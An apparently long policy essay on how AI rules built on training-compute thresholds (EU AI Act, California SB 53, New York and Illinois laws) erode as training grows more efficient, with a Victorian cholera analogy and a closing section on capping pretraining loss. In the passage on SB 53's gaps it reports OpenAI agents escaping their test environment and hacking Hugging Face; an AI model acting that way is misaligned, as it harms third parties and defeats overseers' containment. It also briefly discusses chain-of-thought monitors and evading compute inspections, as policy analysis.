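# Designing AI policy that survives the failure of its technical assumptions

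## What it means for a rule to rest on a technical claim

Many government and company rules for AI depend on a claim about how the technology works. A legislature requires safety tests for any model trained with a very large amount of computing because its advisers believe that more computing makes a model more capable. A company promises not to release a model that fails the company's tests because its engineers believe that the tests would expose a dangerous one. These beliefs can be wrong, but the law or promise stays in force even then, and developers keep filing reports and running tests whether or not these still protect anybody. The problem is older than AI. Regulators of food, radiation and genetic research all based rules on scientific premises that later proved wrong or came into doubt.

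A policy survives the failure of a technical assumption if its duties still do some good afterward, or at least do little harm until someone revises them.

### From harm to duty

Lawmakers start from a harm they want to prevent and end with a duty, which is what the rule requires someone to do, such as report, test, publish or withhold something. The rule relies on a technical claim, a statement about how a technology or hazard works, to connect the two. The claim supplies a proxy, something measurable that the rule uses in place of the danger. The trigger is the condition that brings the duty into force, and a trigger set at a number is called a threshold.

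Suppose the harm is an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. The technical claim is that models trained with more computation can do more, including more dangerous things, so the amount of computation is a usable proxy for dangerous abilities. The trigger is then a threshold for training computation, such as 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in several American rules. The duty might be to notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities.

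Policymakers base rules on technical measures rather than on the harm itself partly because nobody can measure the harm in advance. A regulator can't order the registration of every model that will one day help a terrorist, because even the developers don't know which models those are. Courts can punish people afterwards, but for a large enough harm that comes too late. Firms also need to know whether a rule covers them, preferably before they spend money on training. A developer can't be sure whether a rule for "dangerous" models covers its own, but its engineers can estimate the number of operations from their hardware and schedule before training starts.

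The drawback for lawmakers is that the rule measures danger only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes computing as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk. The rule in the example therefore rests on two claims, that more computing means more capability and that more capability means more risk, and either can fail on its own. A developer might find a way to get the same capabilities from less computing, or a very capable model might pose little risk because only a few vetted people can use it.

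How much a faulty technical claim matters depends on the duty that rests on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable measure now available for first identifying models that regulators should look at more closely, but that it should not be used alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The same reasoning applies in other fields. A false alarm wastes a few engineers' time if a crude proxy only decides who must fill in a form and run some tests, but if the proxy decides who may proceed, no further check will catch its errors.

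### Some terms from AI

The amount of computing in the example is called training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to do 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips running without interruption would need about twelve days.

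Developers spend that compute in stages. A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts questions or tasks and receives a reward for good answers or completed work, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it misleads its users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Several laws define the term by training compute, so the proxy is part of the legal definition.

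### How the claim can fail

Some technical claims are false from the start. Correcting a figure won't help then, because the duty either has some other justification or has none. Other claims were true when lawmakers relied on them but later became false, often because the technology changed. The drafting may have been sensible except that nobody arranged for the claim to be reviewed. Sometimes the proxy does track the danger, but the threshold is set at the wrong number. This is the easiest failure to repair, provided somebody has the power to change the threshold without passing a new law.

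People in a dispute often can't tell how a technical claim has failed. Suppose a developer trains an unusually capable model with a tenth of the usual compute. One observer concludes that the law's compute threshold is ten times too high. Another concludes that compute used to track capability but no longer does, and a sceptic says that it never did. The event is evidence for all three views, but each observer would change the law in a quite different way.

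### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for the science to settle would avoid some of these mistakes, but it runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, stated in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects appear only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and arrange social and economic life around it, which also makes it hard to change.

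An early rule therefore has to rest on claims that nobody can yet check properly. Collingridge proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling complain that the many people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with these remedies in any depth.

Time doesn't always bring agreement, either. London had four cholera epidemics in 34 years and collected a great deal of data on them, but its doctors were still arguing about the cause during the last one.

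### London's sewers and the miasma theory

For much of the nineteenth century, most doctors thought that disease came from bad air. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) describes this miasma theory, which held that people fell ill by inhaling air tainted by sewage, corpses, rotting plants or the breath of the sick. The theory was wrong about cholera, which people usually catch from water contaminated with an infected person's faeces. The physician John Snow published evidence for the water route in 1849. After the epidemic of 1854, a government committee investigated one of Snow's best cases and rejected his explanation, and officials had still not accepted it when he died in 1858.

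Sanitary policy in the 1840s followed the chain from harm to duty quite closely. The harm was epidemic disease, and the technical claim was that foul air caused it. Stench and visible filth were the proxy, a cesspit or foul drain near houses was the trigger, and the duty was to remove the filth from where people lived. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts that the authorities banned cesspits in towns for a period and sent house and street refuse straight into the rivers. In London, according to a surveyor's report quoted in Allen's *Cleansing the City* (2008), crews had flushed more than 290 miles of old sewer by February 1849 and removed about 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, nearly all of which went into the Thames.

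Private companies piped water from the Thames and a tributary, the Lea, into well over 100,000 London homes. This had once been tolerable, because until 1815 the law kept household drains out of the sewers. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, report general agreement among historians that the serious decline in the city's water began only in the early nineteenth century. So the assumption that the river was fit to drink from was roughly true until flush toilets and new drains made it false.

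Edwin Chadwick, the most influential sanitary reformer of the period, knew that drainage would pollute rivers, but he judged the consequences "almost inappreciable" beside the illness that came from leaving filth in crowded districts. He was right that both polluted rivers and filth harm health, but his estimate of their relative harm was badly off.

Cholera was already in the city during the winter of the flushing. At its peak, in September 1849, it killed more than 2,000 Londoners in a week (Stieva, 2023, *Public Health Interventions in Historical Perspective*). *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London* (Halliday, 1997) lists 14,137 deaths in that epidemic, compared with 6,536 in 1832 and 10,738 in 1854. Nobody can say how many of these deaths the flushing caused, because leaking cesspits had also been fouling the wells and toilets had been emptying into the river for a generation.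 But Davenport and colleagues attribute most of London's large outbreaks between 1831 and 1866 to sewage in the piped water, and the flushing crews added sewage to the rivers that supplied the pipes.

The same theory then led to a much better result. In the hot June of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that people near it, including Members of Parliament, feared for their health. Parliament let Joseph Bazalgette, the chief engineer of the Metropolitan Board of Works, go ahead with a plan for the main drainage of London, which the Board built between 1859 and 1874. Its intercepting sewers caught the contents of the old sewers before they reached the river in the city and carried them to outfalls further east. Legislators wanted to get rid of the smell, but the sewers acted against cholera by keeping excrement out of drinking water. The reformers "had done the right thing for the wrong reason",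 as the historian E. C. Midwinter wrote in a line Halliday quotes.

### The outbreak of 1866

When cholera returned to London in 1866, most of the city's new sewers were working, which makes the outbreak something like an experiment. North of the Thames, the high-level and middle-level sewers were in full operation by the start of 1865, as a member of the Board told the House of Commons (Hansard, 13 February 1865). The low-level sewer, which was to serve the East End, had been laid but had no pumps. Bazalgette wrote in August 1866 that the Abbey Mills pumping station would not be ready until the following summer.

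The outbreak killed 5,596 people in London. Stieva counted about 71 per cent of the deaths in the eastern districts. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, compared the death rates there with those of the earlier epidemics.

| District | Water company (main supplier first) | 1849 | 1854 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepney | East London, New River | 62 | 48 | 116 |
| St George in the East | East London | 42 | 36 | 97 |
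| Poplar | East London | 71 | 42 | 89 |
| Whitechapel | East London, New River | 64 | 45 | 76 |
| Mile End | East London | 31 | 28 | 64 |
| Bethnal Green | East London | 90 | 23 | 63 |
| Shoreditch | New River, East London | 76 | 23 | 11 |
| All London | | 62 | 46 | 18 |

*Cholera deaths per 10,000 people. Source: Farr's figures, in Halliday.*

Between 1849 and 1866 the rate fell by more than two thirds across the whole city but rose in five of these seven districts. Halliday traces how the infection probably got into the water. A labourer named Hedges and his wife died of cholera in Bromley by Bow on 27 June. Their toilet emptied into the Lea half a mile below the East London Water Company's reservoirs at Old Ford, and the incoming tide would have carried the sewage up towards the reservoirs. A working low-level sewer could have taken that sewage away if the local board had required the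 house to be connected to it. Bazalgette complained that summer that the board was still letting houses and factories drain into the Lea.

This is a suggestive but far from clean test of the sewers, mainly because the water company had broken the law. An 1852 Act required it to filter its water and barred it from supplying water from uncovered reservoirs so close to the city. A government inspector, Captain Tyler, found that one of its carpenters had let water from an old open reservoir into the supply three times in 1866. Tyler estimated 4,363 cholera deaths in July and August, 93 per cent of them in areas that the company served wholly or in part. Shoreditch, which took most of its water from another company, was only lightly affected. Two safeguards were missing in the same place at the same time, so nobody can tell from the death rates how much either would have done alone. The sewers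 also don't fully explain the low rates elsewhere, because the companies on the Thames had by then moved their intakes above the tidal stretch of the river.

Stieva raises a different doubt, which is that cholera was also milder in other countries in 1866, so the strain was probably less virulent. That weakens any comparison with 1849, but it doesn't explain why 116 people in every 10,000 died in Stepney and only 4 in Kensington in the same epidemic. How much credit the sewers deserve remains uncertain, but it is clear enough that they could help by keeping sewage out of the drinking water, since people died in large numbers where sewage still reached it.

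Few public health officials drew that conclusion. Luckin (1977), in *The Final Catastrophe*, found that most of London's medical officers still blamed foul air, overcrowding and dirty habits, with bad water at most one cause among several. The acting officer for Mile End claimed he had never seen "a single reliable fact" in favour of the water theory. Luckin describes even the debate behind the Act of 1852 as mostly about political and economic control of the water companies, and less about fear of disease. Despite the officers' doubts, the Board put temporary pumps on the low-level sewer, and London had no further cholera epidemic. A medical officer of the London County Council later reported no evidence that the public water supply had caused any of the scattered cases after 1866.

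### The question for every case

Flushing and interception both came from the false theory that bad air causes cholera, but only interception still has a reason without it. Flushing moves excrement into the water supply, so without the theory there is no reason to use it against cholera. *Causal narratives in public health* distinguishes mechanisms that cause a disease from mechanisms that prevent it, and lawmakers can be wrong about the cause while the prevention works. When a rule's technical claim fails, the test is whether what the rule requires reduces the harm in a way that doesn't depend on the claim.

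With hindsight, it is easy to judge whether Victorian London's sewage duties worked. In 1865 Bazalgette told fellow engineers that, however "occult" the connection between drains and death might be, unhealthy places had become free of disease once somebody drained them properly. That evidence supports the duty to drain whatever causes cholera, but it is only part of the answer. Chadwick could have offered much the same evidence for flushing by looking only at the streets that the crews had cleaned. Flushing sent London's sewage past the water companies' intakes and harmed people who drank from the river, whereas interception sent it to outfalls downstream of the intakes. Anyone checking a duty therefore has to follow the hazard to wherever the duty sends it.

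## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra rules. Each set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP because larger training runs had for several years produced more capable models. Larger runs still do when nothing else changes, but developers also change many other things. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold that American states use.

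### The provisions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the pattern for these laws by requiring developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They had to include how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in adversarial tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The Secretary of Commerce could change both thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, no developer had released a model above the 10^26 threshold by then.

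Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark scores or its number of business users. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object.

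The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, returns to the American threshold. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that has trained such a model, or begun to, must publish a short transparency report with each new one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

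New York and Illinois followed California. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois act, SB 315, as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. Its description of catastrophic risk repeats California's wording about death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But Illinois added a requirement for yearly audits by an independent third party, which *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins) calls the first in the country.

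| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Who faces the strictest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Any developer above the line | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25, open to rebuttal | Any provider above the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Starts January 2027 |
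| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Starts January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10^25 | Large developers | Draft |

The compute threshold in the state laws predates them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. The Illinois governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. By then, the order had been out of force for almost eighteen months and the threshold was nearly three years old.

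### Anthropic's draft and David Sacks's objection

Congress has not replaced the executive order. One of the drafts before it in 2026 came from Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 but since June had recommended a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft in October. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could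 Raise Costs*).

A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second manages perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million. The lower line is out of reach for a hobbyist, but a well-funded start-up could cross it now, and more will as chips get cheaper, so Sacks is right about the direction. A revenue line like California's would answer most of the complaint about small firms, though, because a start-up with $20 million in sales would escape the heavier duties whatever it spent on training. Sacks's other premise, that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, looked much weaker four days later.

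### Scaling laws

The technical claim behind all these lines comes from scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that this formula described them well:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words the model reads in training. Adding parameters or text lowers the loss by less and less, and never below 1.69.

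Parameters and tokens also determine the compute. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about twice as much work again to calculate how to adjust the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so:

C = 6 × N × D

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. An engineer can do this calculation before training starts, and an outsider can do it afterwards if the developer publishes the parameter and token counts.

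The two formulas together link compute to loss. Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for it. With ten times the compute, split equally between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss drops to 1.86. Drops this small have come with large gains in what models can do.

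The same paper also shows that a developer can build a more capable model without using more compute. An older model called Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on far less text, so the two took about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam of academic subjects and Gopher 60 per cent, because the developer had learned to use its compute better. This matters to lawmakers because scaling laws predict the effect of more compute when the training method stays fixed, while a legal threshold has to work as methods change.

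### How quickly a fixed line erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it triples every year, training a model that initially took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / 3^t FLOP after t years, with no loss of capability. That is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

Tripling a year is a reasonable guess. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range for the halving time was wide, from five to fourteen months, so a tenfold saving could take anything from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

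At the tripling rate, a developer in December 2026 could use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. The smaller figure is less than a third of even the European threshold. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, would offset about two years of these gains, so the threshold would need lowering again around the end of 2028.

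Developers also buy more and better chips, so the largest training runs keep growing, and models with ordinary abilities for their day exceed the threshold too. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small model with dangerous abilities and cover a large one that nobody has reason to worry about.

### Gains that the compute count misses

Ho and colleagues measured progress only in pretraining. Developers have since found other ways to improve a model's abilities, and a FLOP count reflects these poorly or not at all.

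At least in California, compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal threshold, but an operation used there can improve a model far more than one used in pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures that show this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and its supplementary material. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and some 2.8 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning added about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent, and raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Developers may not keep getting such large gains from so little compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having had about as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

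Distillation is harder for the law to handle. A developer has a strong model write out answers and trains a weaker one to imitate them. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the same contest, while another copy of the open model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on each one twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the model's own pretraining had taken. The ability had needed a lot of compute, but most of it went into the stronger model. New York's legislature addressed this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no such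 clause.

Synthetic data, meaning text generated by one model to train another, raises the same difficulty in pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, had 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, many of them synthetic. Its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the European threshold. In Microsoft's tests, it scored 56 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 51 per cent for GPT-4o, the much larger model that generated much of its synthetic data. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which leaves it unclear whether that compute counts.

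Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, solved 74 per cent of problems from the mathematics contest when it answered each once. It solved 83 per cent when OpenAI let it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common result, and 93 per cent with 1,000 attempts and a program to rank them. The model and its training compute were the same throughout. A user with enough money can therefore draw abilities from a model that its developer may not have tested, and a model just below the threshold can match one above it, though at a higher price per answer.

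### How many models will cross each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models the thresholds would catch. Kumar and Manning projected the world's stock of AI compute, the share that developers would spend on training, and how developers would divide that share between large and small runs. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90 per cent confidence in each range. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

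A threshold can also be relative, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In one forecast, this threshold catches about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That stability would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, and nobody would have to keep amending the threshold.

A relative threshold also has drawbacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a rival trains one twenty times larger, but new models like it would no longer be covered. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest training run, which laboratories usually keep secret. And if Sacks is right that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a relative threshold would now be about 10^26, the same as the states' thresholds, and would miss the same Claude models.

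### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute behind its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more of them. He concludes that compute tracks progress at the frontier less accurately than people had expected. He still considers it an important input to AI research, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and at how fast AI is accelerating research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a full summary of his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

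The statement came out on the same day as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss in reply to a proposal from OpenAI. Readers quickly asked whether the compute figure covered only pretraining. Anthropic clarified that it also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). This matters legally because SB 53 counts those stages too.

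In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, a user who estimates the size of unpublished training runs, cautioned against reading too much into the word "most". Nesov thinks several of the Opus models were under the threshold, but the stronger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If so, Anthropic's best models still took the most compute, much as the scaling laws would suggest. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, so even a careful outsider's estimate was too high by a factor of at least three.

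The disclosure fits the view that compute still matters but the threshold is out of date, so it is poor evidence that compute never tracked capability. Anthropic itself mostly proposes lowering the threshold. McCandlish accepts that this could restrict Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### What it means for the state laws

Anthropic will probably remain a "frontier developer" in California, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to qualify. The law protects whistleblowers at such a company if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties apply to each model separately. If Anthropic trains a Claude model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for that model or cover it in its published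 safety framework, and it is "encouraged, but not required" to report a critical incident that involves it. A company whose models are all below the threshold has no duties under the law, however capable those models are.

McCandlish also blames the compute line for a known gap in SB 53, which did not cover the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment. The law's reporting threshold is another possible explanation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident fell short of that threshold. SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to those with deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and lowering the compute line would not change that.

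Lawmakers amended SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, which could have kept the compute threshold current. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission could act on the same news without a new statute, but it has less need to because its threshold is already where Anthropic wants the American one.

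SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to state how much compute was used to train a model. Californians learned that most of the year's Claude models were below the law's compute threshold because Anthropic chose to disclose it, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Other developers have made no such disclosure, so the public can't tell how many of their models the law covers.

### What it means for agreements between countries

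Several proposals for slowing AI down internationally depend on inspectors who can find every large cluster of chips. Chips are physical objects that come from a handful of factories and use a lot of power, so governments can track them much more easily than they can track ideas. These proposals assume that training a dangerous model takes more chips than someone breaking the rules could hide.

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 of the chips in the earlier example, and a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900, which would fit in one modest building. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements and cites Plan A as an example. Plan A treats it as safe for developers to publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If unmonitored clusters can exploit them too, publishing them helps developers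 who break the agreement. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan modelled and that a pause could not last as long.

Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Suppose that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A cheat using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. On those guesses, the inspectors have lost some of their margin but can still find the cluster. They also have trouble counting operations, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast, by Nesov's figures. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran and for how long could therefore misjudge the number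 of operations by a factor of four, and most laws and proposals count operations without regard to precision.

Some agreements are less vulnerable than others to improvements in training efficiency. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and would also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues clearly expected the compute limit to become less effective over time. But governments would have to police research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

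Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all the chip-hours it uses and what for, instead of limiting single training runs. Auditors could then check that the company had moved compute away from making models more capable. In their illustration, making models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. They concede that the basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. The scheme still works if training runs get smaller, because the log records a thousand small runs as well as it records one big one. It would be weaker than it looks, though, if researchers made fast progress with the remaining 20 per cent.

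### The arguments for and against compute lines

Defenders of compute thresholds never claimed that they were very precise. Heim and Koessler proposed training compute as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination, and it has advantages for that purpose that no other measure shares. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. The figure is also hard to distort by accident or by gaming a test, and it rises with cost, so firms above the threshold can usually afford to comply.

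Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that better algorithms help every developer, including those with the most compute. The largest developers would therefore normally reach a new ability first, and others would follow as it became cheaper. A government that watches the largest training runs should then get some warning before a dangerous ability spreads. This argument is stronger for the largest developers than for the largest runs. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, but by McCandlish's account, some of its models that advanced the frontier did not come from especially large runs.

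Critics object that the filter lets too much through and that people come to trust it. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number. Hooker notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the slightly older Falcon with 180 billion. By the formula above, Llama 3 used about a fifth of the compute. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold. He warned that small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but includes a legislative finding that smaller developers' models may one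 day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

I think most defenders would now concede that the critics are right about the number, but the critics have not offered another measure that works before training. Testing finds dangerous abilities only once they exist. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure for a secretive start-up with rich backers. California's own advisers seem to be moving away from size. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, with independent testing through training and release. Those standards would cover capable small models, but also the small firms that Sacks worries about.

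### Which duties still have a reason

The assumption that a training compute threshold identifies dangerous models was roughly true in 2023, when a model above 10^26 FLOP would have been more capable than anything on the market. In late 2026, a model below that threshold can't be assumed safe, because it can be among the most capable, and exceeding the threshold is becoming a less reliable sign that a model is dangerous.

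Most of the state laws' requirements would make sense without a compute threshold. An incident report tells officials what went wrong, which is just as useful when the model is small. The protection of whistleblowers and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk don't depend on compute. A published safety framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so compute only determines who has to write one. The problem in each case is the compute trigger, which legislators could widen without changing the duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. That evidence will be skewed, however, if the law collects it only from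 the largest training runs.

The case for requiring developers to notify a regulator when a training run crosses a compute threshold is weaker than it used to be, but notification takes almost no effort and gives the regulator a record of compute to compare with what each model turned out to be able to do. Europe's heavier duties are more of a problem. If a hundred or more models pass 10^25 FLOP by 2028, many will be well behind the best models of their time, and testing each of them for systemic risk will have little value. The provider's right to rebut the presumption helps only if the Commission grants such requests fairly freely.

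There is no longer a technical reason to exempt models trained with less compute than the threshold. There may still be an economic reason, since the exemption spares small firms, but a revenue threshold does that more directly.

A permanent ban on training runs above a fixed size depends on the claim more than any of these duties does, because no later check catches models trained below the limit. The ban would still slow developers down. But if efficiency triples every year, 4.2 years after the ban begins a developer can train a model within the limit that would have needed 100 times as much compute when the ban began.

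## The 2026 proposal to cap pretraining loss

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Pretraining loss doesn't have this weakness, since better algorithms lower it just as more compute does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss to slow the leading developers down. To start the discussion, he published OpenAI's own loss figures, which laboratories normally keep secret.

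Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki also asks for shared norms on testing the next models, in the paragraph that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full. By the time anyone first uses these models, developers would have challenged their safety cases, which are the arguments that the models are safe enough to use.

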